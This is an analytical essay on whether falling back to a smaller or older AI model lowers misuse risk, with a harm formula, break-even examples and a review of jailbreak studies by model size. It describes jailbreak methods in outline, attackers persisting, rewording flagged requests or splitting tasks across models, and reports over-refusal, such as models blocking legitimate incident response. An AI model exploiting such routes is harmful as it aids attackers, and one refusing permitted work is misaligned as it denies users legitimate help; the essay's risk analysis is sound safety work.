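# Does Falling Back to a Smaller or Older AI Model Reduce Risk?

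## What it means to fall back to a weaker model

An AI service falls back when it sends a request to a smaller or older model than the one that would normally answer it. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes an example from June 2026. A researcher who maintains a widely used genomics program asked Claude Fable 5, then the newest public model from the AI company Anthropic, to help rewrite the program in another programming language. The service flagged the request as a safety concern, rejected it and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 was less powerful but not old, since Anthropic had released it earlier the same year (Fortune, 2026).

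In this case, Fable 5 is the primary model, which normally answers, and Opus 4.8 is the fallback model, which answers in its place. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off. The service reruns the blocked request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The same model can be a primary in some cases and a fallback in others. Opus 5, a later model, is the fallback for Fable 5 on biology questions, and some of its own cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

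A company can also restrict what a model will do without changing the model, and users may have no way to tell. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on work towards building the most advanced language models. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong tradeoff and that it would make the safeguards visible. Anthropic now openly sends flagged requests of this kind to an Opus model, which is an ordinary fallback.

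### Four occasions for the switch

Services switch models for four reasons, which are worth keeping apart because each sends a different mix of requests to the fallback model.

A safety fallback happens when a safeguard flags a request. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model's skill in cybersecurity and biology could do serious damage if misused, but that the company still wanted to release it, and that an answer from Opus 4.8 would serve people far better than a refusal. Anthropic tuned the safeguards to flag too much rather than too little, and at launch they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The requests that reach a fallback model this way include those from attackers the safeguard caught and from many people like Patro, so they are not a random sample.

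A capacity fallback happens because the primary model is overloaded, out of service or too expensive. Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be high and hard to predict, so it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough computing power. Until then, subscribers who did not buy extra credits would have had to use a weaker model. In a shortage like this, requests go to the fallback model whether or not they are harmful.

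Some businesses routinely use a capacity fallback on purpose to save money. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) put the price of Fable 5 at double that of Opus 4.8. At those prices, a business that moved half its requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would cut its bill by a quarter, if both models used the same amount of text per request. A router or a cascade usually makes the choice. A router reads each request and picks one model to answer it. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers first and passes on the requests it seems unable to handle. Both try to keep easy requests on the cheaper model, and these can include harmful requests.

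The last occasion for falling back is when a company withdraws the stronger model. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it. Anthropic could no longer serve anyone who was not a US citizen and had no practical way to check citizenship, so, by Patro's account, it withdrew the model for a couple of weeks. A rollback is a more orderly version, in which a company replaces a deployed model with an earlier one. In both cases, all users lose access to the model at once, regardless of topic or risk.

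### Smaller, older and less safeguarded

People call a model "weaker" when it is smaller, older, or worse on tests. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and it has no fixed relation to age. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.2 family, from 2024, includes a model with about one billion. A fallback model can also be newer than the primary. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's next most capable model was Opus 4.8. By August 2026, Fable 5's biology fallbacks went to Opus 5, which beats Opus 4.8 across the board and so must have come out after Fable 5.

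A model's safeguards can vary independently of its size, age and ability. Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, called Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. The underlying model is the same. Falling back to an earlier model can also weaken the safeguards. One of the outside testers Anthropic engaged found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cybersecurity requests more robust than those of Opus 4.8 or Opus 4.7, and the still earlier Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block such requests. This evidence covers only one field, Anthropic chose to publish it, and the comparison probably counts the filters that trigger the fallback among Fable 5's safeguards. Still, it suggests that a cybersecurity request that falls back may go to a less capable model with weaker safeguards.

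The same announcement reports an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or going along with their misuse. Mythos 5 scored low, about the same as Opus 4.8, so falling back to Opus 4.8 brings no improvement on that measure.

Distillation and quantization produce weaker substitutes that are no older than the original model. Distillation trains a new, smaller model on a large one's outputs. Whether the small model learns the large one's refusals depends on which outputs the developer used. Outsiders can distill a model without permission, and Anthropic worries that such copies would come close to its best models in ability and reach the public without suitable safeguards. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight instead of 140 at 16 bits. The parameter count stays the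 same, but the rounding can reduce accuracy, and developers have to test separately whether it also weakens refusals.

### How models refuse, and how refusals fail

A language model first learns to predict text, and absorbs harmful knowledge in the process. In a later stage called safety training, developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering acceptable ones. This changes what the model tends to say but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker can sometimes extract it.

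A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it or set it up to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across a whole range of harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in its safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks that preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly.

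Researchers measure this resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer as judged by some stated method. The rate means little unless readers know what counted as an attempt. For Fable 5, the outside tester just mentioned sent single harmful requests, some of them wrapped in one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind and start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. A rate from the first kind of test does little to predict the result of the second. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, of getting through at least once.

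Because safety training sometimes fails, companies add safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that flag risky requests or answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where a classifier flags harmless content, from false negatives, where it misses harmful content. The company deliberately set its biology safeguards to also flag some requests that were very likely benign. Because a classifier is separate from the model that answers, a service can use its flag to switch models, which would be harder to do with a refusal from the model itself. The fallback model has its own safeguards, which may block the request again.

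All of this concerns people who want something harmful, but honest users run into different failures. One is hallucination, when a model presents a false statement as fact. Another is over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless request, which can be very common where the safeguards are broad. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a separate test of long tasks, the refusal rate was about 35 percent, and the service switched to Opus 4.8 partway through the work.

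### Where the idea entered AI policy

The proposal to keep an older model in reserve predates these products. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) asked what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, either because testing missed something or because users found ways to make the model more capable. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed their approach from how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. In their framework, a developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people may call the model, reduce its capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. All five measures require the developer to control access, so none of them works for a model whose weights anyone can download.

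O'Brien and colleagues include falling back in their worked example of a threshold. A company discovers that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to a list of customers whose safety depends on it. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of the model until the company has fixed the vulnerability or removed the capability. Removing the capability is harder because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. That probably explains some of the appeal of an older model, which may never have had the capability.

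The paper treats fallback for dependent users as a separate duty. Pulling a model can break software that other companies have built on it, and in some industries people could die as a result. The paper asks developers and their customers to agree on backups in advance and write them into contracts, chiefly for safety-critical uses. The backup might be a previous model, ordinary software or a human operator. In an incident, the developer should contact safety-critical customers first. Even a planned substitution can fail for simple reasons. For example, if the replacement accepts shorter inputs, every prompt over the new limit stops working.

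The paper is more cautious about older models than its threshold example suggests. Full market removal can include pulling previous versions too, when it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power. The company shuts the model down and does not replace it with any earlier model until it has checked whether those could do the same. A footnote adds that relying on a fallback can be riskier than keeping AI out of a decision in the first place, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons.

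O'Brien and colleagues wrote a plan for emergencies and did not measure how last-generation models behave. A later paper from the same group, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), includes deployment corrections as a standard part of what developers should prepare. Neither paper establishes whether the older model is safer.

### The assumption under test

The assumption is that when a weaker model answers in place of the primary one, the expected harm goes down. It contains three questions:

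1. Does the weaker model comply with harmful requests less often?
2. When it does comply, does its help do less harm?
3. Does it serve honest users safely?

Companies that defend safety fallback mostly argue that the weaker model is less able to help an attacker. Anthropic says the model that takes over Fable 5's flagged biology requests "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". This is a claim about uplift, the help a model gives such a user beyond what they could get elsewhere, and it can be true even if the weaker model complies more readily than the primary one. Whether it is true also depends on the task. After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic reported that every model it had tried, including the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one software vulnerability. For a task like that, switching to a weaker model doesn't reduce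 the help an attacker gets.

The third question tends to get less attention, although it may concern most of the people affected. When Anthropic redrew its biology classifier in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its own tests. So by the company's later standard, most of the biology requests it had been diverting were acceptable for Fable 5 to answer. The people who sent them, including some who asked about symptoms and lab results, had been getting answers from a less capable model.

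## The theory: when a weaker model lowers expected harm

Compliance, harm per answer and errors to honest users fit into one formula. Take a stream of requests that a service could hand to a fallback model, and suppose that the primary model answers them instead. The expected harm per request is

L = h × c × s + (1 − h) × e × d

where

- h is the share of requests that come from people seeking to do harm
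- c is the compliance rate, the share of those harmful requests that the model helps with
- s is the severity, the average harm that one such answer enables
- e is the share of honest requests on which the model makes a damaging error, such as a hallucination or a needless refusal
- d is the average damage from one such error.

The product h × c × s is the misuse term, and the rest is the honest-user term. The symbols c′, s′, e′ and d′ are the same quantities for the fallback model. The share h has no prime because the requests are the same whichever model answers them.

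Serious estimates of misuse risk use more detailed methods. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a novice would keep trying to cause large-scale harm, and how likely the novice is to succeed after a given amount of time. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The developer then estimates the risk with the protected model on the market and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. The short formula leaves out time and effort, but it is enough to show what a switch of models has to achieve.

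### The break-even condition

Fallback lowers misuse harm when c′ × s′ is less than c × s. Dividing both sides by c × s′ gives

c′ / c < s / s′

The left side is the factor by which compliance rises, and the right side is the factor by which harm per answer falls. Fallback lowers expected harm only if harm per answer falls by a larger factor than compliance rises.

Suppose the primary model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests and the fallback model with 6 percent, and each compliant answer from the primary model enables 1 unit of harm.

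| Who answers | Compliance rate | Harm per compliant answer | Expected harm per harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model | 2% | 1 | 0.020 |
| Fallback model, a quarter of the harm | 6% | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Fallback model, half of the harm | 6% | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Nobody (outright refusal) | 0% | none | 0 |

Because compliance triples in this example, falling back lowers expected harm only if the fallback model's answers enable less than a third as much harm as the stronger model's. The rates are hypothetical but plausible. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reported compliance rates of 2.72 percent for Fable 5 and 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8 under two families of attack. At those rates, Opus 4.8's answers would have to enable less than 47 percent as much harm as Fable 5's.

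Extra errors on honest requests can outweigh a small reduction in harm from misuse. Suppose one request in ten is harmful and the fallback's answers enable a quarter of the harm. Fallback then prevents 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0005, units of harm per request. If the fallback model also makes a damaging error on one more honest request in every hundred, it adds 0.9 × 0.01 × d units, where d is the harm from each error. The two cancel when d is about an eighteenth of a unit. An ordinary mistake does far less harm than that if the unit is a step towards a biological weapon, but it could easily do that much if the unit is a rude message or a crude scam.

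Here too, a fallback model chosen only for its low compliance can refuse too many harmless requests. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared 44 models and found that the one with the lowest rate of harmful output refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

### Whether capability predicts severity

The example assumed a value for s′. In practice, advocates of fallback infer it from capability, reasoning that a weaker model is less knowledgeable and worse at reasoning, so its help must be worth less. That seems right on average, but individual cases can differ widely from the average.

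For many tasks, severity depends mostly on whether the fallback model can do the task at all. If it can't, s′ is close to zero. If both models can, s′ equals s, and fallback increases expected harm whenever the fallback model complies more often. One such task is the exploit demonstration that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the report that led to the export controls. So an average of "a quarter of the harm" might mean that the fallback model is fully adequate for a quarter of the tasks and useless for the rest. An attacker who can choose the task will choose from that quarter, and the expected harm from this attacker triples.

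This is a reason to compare models on the specific harm at issue rather than by overall rank. Anthropic does this in its case for its biology fallback, which rests on the fallback model's lower biological capability.

Severity also depends on the user's expertise. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, a jailbreak scores lower if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. A weaker model that is often wrong would therefore help a novice much less than you would expect from its best answers. An expert who can spot the bad answers would lose less.

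The value of s used in the multiplication has to describe the answers that attackers actually obtain, because a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this effect on questions with checkable answers. One technique cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics by up to 91 percent, and techniques that succeeded about equally often differed widely in how much they reduced accuracy. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already found that most automated graders overrated jailbreaks, because they gave high marks to models that did not refuse but could not give a useful answer.

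Multiplying a compliance rate measured under attack by a capability score measured without an attack will therefore overstate the harm. The estimated ratio of harm between two models might still be accurate, since *The Jailbreak Tax* found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of more capable models by at least as much. But if the primary model is better defended than the fallback, an attacker may need a jailbreak that degrades its answers more, which would narrow the gap in severity that fallback relies on.

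### The requests that reach the fallback model

Published safety scores are averages over a test set, but the effect of a fallback depends on the two models' harm rates on the requests a service diverts. Bhatti and Vaddina express this as an identity for routers, in which the change in total harm equals the share of requests diverted multiplied by the difference between the two models' harm rates on those requests. The fallback model's performance on other requests does not affect the result. Theoretical work on deferral, the problem of when a system should pass an input to another model or a person, also treats the choice as specific to each input. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), for instance, lets the deferral cost vary with both the input and the model that receives it.

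In a safety fallback, a classifier uses a request's topic to decide whether to send it to the fallback model. Fallbacks were rare across all Fable 5 sessions at launch, but in *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in locked-down computer environments, Opus 4.8 served 29.9 percent of requests addressed to Fable 5. The fallback model can also be more likely to comply with attacks on the topics that trigger a fallback. In the red-team study, Opus 4.8 complied with 9.24 percent of attacks involving cybersecurity, which is one of those topics for Fable 5, compared with 5.76 percent of attacks overall. The overall average therefore understates the risk of falling back to Opus 4.8.

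Narrowing the classifier raises the share of harmful requests among those diverted to the fallback model. Suppose 100 biology requests are diverted and 2 are harmful. If a better classifier stops diverting 85 of the harmless ones, 15 remain and the harmful share rises from 2 percent to 13 percent, though the total harm is the same. Something similar probably happened in August 2026, when Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier but kept diverting requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

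Attackers also phrase requests differently from test sets. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested twelve models on harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in adversarial framing. The framing multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by between 5.7 and 18.1. In the worked example, a factor of 10 would raise the primary model's compliance from 2 to about 17 percent and the fallback model's from 6 to about 39 percent. The gap would grow from 4 percentage points to 22, but the ratio would shrink from 3 to 2.3. The fallback would then lower expected harm if its answers enabled less than 43 percent as much harm as the primary model's, instead of less than a third.

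Persistence has the same effect. With 200 independent tries, an attacker has a 98 percent chance of getting through the 2 percent model and is almost certain to get through the 6 percent model. The two models then hardly differ in compliance, so the comparison depends on severity. Hostile traffic therefore makes the fallback model look worse in absolute terms but makes the break-even condition easier to meet. The case for fallback is weakest for casual misuse, where people try once or twice and the less guarded model complies more often.

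Two things limit this argument. A company can ban accounts that keep triggering its safeguards, so an attacker may not get 200 tries. And the most skilful attackers may get their requests past the classifier, so that the primary model answers them and the fallback model is never used.

It is also hard to predict which model will do best on the diverted requests. Bhatti and Vaddina picked the model from each pair that was safer on some categories of harmful request. On categories they had held back, this choice produced about 4.5 more harmful answers per 100 requests than a choice made with hindsight. The difference was only about 0.3 when the new requests resembled those used to pick the model.

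### Fallback compared with refusal

The comparison so far has been with letting the primary model answer. In a safety fallback, however, a classifier has already flagged the request, and the service could refuse it. Refusal sets compliance to zero, which removes the misuse term. Since c′ × s′ cannot be negative, a fallback cannot have less misuse risk than refusal. The fallback model in the worked example reduced misuse risk by 0.005 compared with the primary model, but it adds 0.015 compared with refusal.

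Evidence about refusal is easy to mistake for evidence about fallback. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. But for that test, the company set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, as the product does for most customers.

What the added risk buys is usefulness to people whom the classifier flagged by mistake. Let b be the average benefit to an honest user of getting the fallback model's answer instead of a refusal, after subtracting the damage from any errors. Fallback is then worth its price if

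(1 − h) × b > h × c′ × s′

If one request in ten is harmful and we use the lower severity from the example, b must exceed 1/600 of the harm that a compliant answer from the primary model enables. If one in a hundred is harmful, the threshold drops to 1/6,600. The case for fallback is therefore good when a broad classifier flags mostly innocent people. But 1/600 of a catastrophe is still a great deal of harm, and for the worst requests no plausible convenience to honest users would outweigh it. So a service can use the weaker model for most flagged topics and refuse outright on the few that could enable the worst harm.

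The benefit b is real but uneven. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused biomedical questions more often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so falling back to an older model gives the refused users an answer they would not otherwise get. On one set of medical questions with images, the two older models were right 62.3 and 55.0 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for Fable 5. Answers with that accuracy can still help a student a good deal, but they could mislead a patient.

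Developers can also help these users without a second model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes training a model to give whatever part of an answer is safe instead of choosing between full help and none. An AI grader judged the remaining failures less severe, so this method lowers s, whereas refusal training lowers c.

Another argument for fallback is that wrongly refused users may leave for services with fewer safeguards. For example, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its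 own machines. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a similar problem during a security review of his team's software. One commercial system stopped early and another tried to switch to a less capable model, so the team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Both accounts come from people with a stake in open models, and two cases can't show how many users leave. The cases also weaken the argument they seem to support, because fallback keeps users only if the fallback model is willing and able to do the job. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had both refused Hugging Face, so the weaker model was no more useful than the stronger one. Ng's team could have accepted a weaker model but left instead. Hugging Face concluded only that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, and added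 that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

### Harm available elsewhere

Attackers can also switch to another service, which provides the best defence of fallback against the objection that refusal is safer. If a refused attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the fallback model's help adds no harm. This argument is especially strong for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's customers could select that model directly. On this view, s′ should count only uplift, meaning help that the attacker could not have got elsewhere.

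Anthropic's draft severity scale illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model does the same thing.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a discount is justified. It deals with companies that relax their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but its conditions also apply to fallbacks. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. An automatic fallback switches models for them, so they don't need to know which one to try. This may make a difference to a novice who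 would have given up after a refusal, but hardly any to an expert who has already compared the models.

The discount also does not apply to the honest-user term. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of people exposed. A patient who acts on a false answer is harmed just as much even if another service would have given the same answer.

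The marginal risk of a fallback model also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a comparison with the world before modern AI from a comparison with the riskiest models already available. Under the second comparison, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern and notes that developers use inconsistent baselines. Fallback models are prone to this problem. Anthropic has already replaced Opus 4.8 with the stronger Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests, and once the public can use Opus 5 directly, its help adds almost no risk when measured against available models.

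The appropriate baseline depends on the decision. A company choosing between fallback and refusal for a given request should count only the difference its choice makes, which supports the discount. But when the company is deciding whether to sell the fallback model at all, it should not discount harm on the grounds that people could already use that same model to cause it.

### An attacker who can try both models

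The break-even condition assumes that the fallback model replaces the primary one. Often an attacker can try both. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds against the primary model and q the probability that it succeeds against the fallback model. If failures are independent, both models hold out with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

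With failure rates of 2 percent for the primary model and 6 percent for the fallback, this comes to 7.9 percent. Independence is only a convenient assumption. In general, the attacker's probability of success is p + q minus the probability that both models fail on the same request. The attacker succeeds 8 percent of the time if the two models never fail together, and 6 percent of the time if the fallback fails wherever the primary does. The differences are larger for weaker defences. With failure rates of 30 and 40 percent, the attacker succeeds 58 percent of the time if failures are independent, 70 percent if they never overlap, and 40 percent if they overlap completely.

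Real models share some weaknesses but not all. In Bhatti and Vaddina's data on 393 harmful requests, a model in a randomly chosen pair produced harmful output on 33 percent of requests on average, and both models did so on 16 percent. At least one of the two therefore failed on about 51 percent, compared with roughly 55 percent if their failures had been independent. The models shared more weaknesses than chance would produce, but access to a second one still raised the attacker's success rate by about half.

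Even this can understate the risk, because it assumes that one model completes each task alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker, less guarded one. The two models together succeeded much more often than either did alone, and the capable model never produced anything harmful. A safety fallback divides work similarly, since the strong model handles the requests that look innocent and the weaker one handles the rest. How much this adds to the risk depends on how well the fallback model's own safeguards work.

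Access to both models also raises expected harm in the worked example. An attacker who uses the primary model's answer when it complies, and the fallback's otherwise, can expect to cause 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06 × 0.25, or about 0.035 units of harm. That is more than the 0.020 from the primary model alone or the 0.015 from the fallback alone. In a safety fallback, an attacker can often reword a flagged request and try the primary model again. A rollback is closer to true replacement because the primary model is no longer available.

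## Tests by size: are smaller models easier to jailbreak?

The break-even condition depends on how much more often the fallback model complies than the primary one. Model size would be a convenient way to estimate this, because a service could often look it up without running tests. Smaller models tend to comply with more harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak. Results for jailbreaks conflict, probably in part because some attacks only work on models capable enough to follow them.

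### The steepest size trend

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* tested twelve models, ranging from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 671B. The author sent each model 400 harmful requests, 80 in each of five categories, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. A classifier judged whether each reply complied with the request, and one person rechecked a tenth of the replies. Attacks succeeded much less often on larger models in the two families tested at three sizes each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.

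| Model | Parameters | Plain request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
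| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

Falling back from the 72B Qwen model to the 7B one would make jailbreaks succeed about four times as often. It would lower expected harm only if each successful jailbreak of the smaller model enabled less than about a quarter as much harm.

The templates raised the success rate by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and by only 10.8 for the largest, but most of that difference comes from the models' different starting rates. The study therefore also compares log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success rate p. An attack that multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting rate. For the largest Qwen model, the odds rose from 1.8/98.2 to 12.6/87.4, which is a factor of 7.9, or a log-odds increase of 2.06.

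All twelve shifts lie between 1.7 and 2.9 (the factors of 5.7 to 18.1 given earlier). The six small models average 2.33 and the six large ones 2.00, but this gap may not be real, since it almost disappears if the classifier missed a tenth of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones. So the templates weakened small and large models by about the same factor, and the small models already did worse on plain requests. The models ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as under jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match).

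Topic mattered as well as size, which is relevant because safety fallbacks depend on topic. Ten of the twelve models were easier to jailbreak on both cybercrime and fraud than on misinformation and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the 7B Qwen model, jailbreaks succeeded on 53 percent of cybercrime requests and 25 percent of weapons-related ones. For the 70B Llama model, the figures were 21 and 10 percent. With about 80 requests per category, each figure could be off by up to 11 points.

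Two models do not fit the size trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the jailbreak success rate of Llama 3.2 3B, which is nearly the same size. Mixtral-8x7B was much easier to jailbreak than the 70B models. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, in this case about 13B of 47B parameters. Counting only the parameters in use puts it between the 7B and 70B models, which is roughly where it scored. The design doesn't fully explain Mixtral's result, because DeepSeek-V3 shares it and was among the most robust models. Mixtral was also the oldest model in the set.

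### What else separated the small models from the large ones

The classifier agreed with the human reviewer less often on models with higher attack success, so the highest rates in the table are also the least certain. Small models often gave confused replies that neither refused nor complied. These made up 31.1 percent of replies to jailbreaks from the smallest Qwen model and 1.4 percent from the largest. A stress test subtracted all the confused replies from the success rate, as if the classifier had wrongly counted every one as a success.

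The gap between small and large models remains in this test (last column of the table), but most of the trend among the small models disappears. The 0.5B and 7B Qwen models end up less than a point apart. The remaining difference is a step somewhere between 7B and 70B.

The study also ran its models differently on either side of that step. The small models ran on a free cloud processor with 4-bit quantization, while the large ones ran on commercial hosts, which may add their own filters. The decoding rules, which determine how a model picks each next word from the probabilities it has calculated, also differed. The small Qwen and Llama models picked partly at random, Phi-3.5-mini always took the likeliest word, and the hosted models used their hosts' settings. The author did not run any one model both ways, which would have shown how much these differences matter.

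I don't think these differences explain the whole step, because they don't account for the two exceptions. Phi-3.5-mini did well despite running locally at 4 bits, and Mixtral did badly despite running on a commercial host.

One proposed reason for a real size effect is that small models have less capacity to recognise a disguised harmful request. The author tested this in two models by measuring how well their internal activity separated refusals from compliant answers, using Cohen's d, the distance between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. In Phi-3.5-mini, d fell from 6.78 on plain requests to 3.97 on jailbreaks, so the two states stayed distinct. In the 0.5B Qwen model, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, so they largely overlapped. This fits the explanation, but the models come from different developers as well as differing more than sevenfold in size, so the test can't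 isolate the effect of size.

### How much training matters among small models

A larger survey found almost no effect of size among small models. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models of up to 5B parameters from 15 families. They used twelve methods, including making the harmful request directly. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models did badly overall, though. The average attack success rate was above 40 percent for 61 percent of them, and 37 percent complied with more than half of the direct requests.

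Models of identical size often differed more than models of different sizes. In the survey, seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1B parameters, had average attack success rates ranging from 25.7 to 58.8 percent. The survey also includes two versions of MiniCPM-2B, one trained only on example answers and the other trained further on which of two answers people prefer. The extra training raised compliance with plain requests from 18.6 to 45.7 percent. Developers usually add this training to make a model more helpful, but it can evidently undo refusals if the examples don't cover safety well enough.

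Wang and colleagues found that models trained on more text were better at resisting plain requests, but not the more advanced attacks. They conclude that details of training explain more of the variation than size does. Their evidence for this is correlational, since models from different developers differ in many ways at once.

Phi-3.5-mini was only slightly more resistant than Llama 3.2 3B in this survey, with an average attack success rate of 36 percent compared with 39 percent. Its much larger lead in the twelve-model study may be specific to the templates used there.

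Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models below 4B and three of 7B or 8B, and reached a different conclusion. They report that safety improves with size, and more clearly under jailbreaks than under plain harmful requests. Their figures for single families do not support the claim about jailbreaks. As Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5B to 1.5B to 3B, compliance with plain requests fell from 7.9 to 1.3 to 0.8 percent, but average jailbreak success rose from 34 to 42 to 50 percent. Between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, jailbreak success rose from 7 to 24 percent. The overall trend probably reflects which families the small models came from.

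### Attacks that need a capable reader

A disguised request works only if the model can understand it, so a less capable model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with plain requests. In tests by Yi and colleagues, TinyLlama complied with 64 percent of plain requests, but the five jailbreaks succeeded only 35 percent of the time on average, because it often answered them with meaningless phrases. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in several model families. The models that best resisted complex attacks also gave the least relevant replies, and small models rarely fell for requests in less common languages because they knew those languages poorly.

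The same mechanism can make a larger model more vulnerable. In the survey, two attacks written in meaningful language succeeded more often against larger models, with rank correlations of +0.44 and +0.50 between success and model size. The second succeeded 41 percent of the time against the 0.6B version of Qwen3 and 96 percent of the time against the 14B version, even though the larger model complied with fewer plain requests. But the first attack went against this trend in Qwen3, succeeding much less often against the 14B version than against any smaller one.

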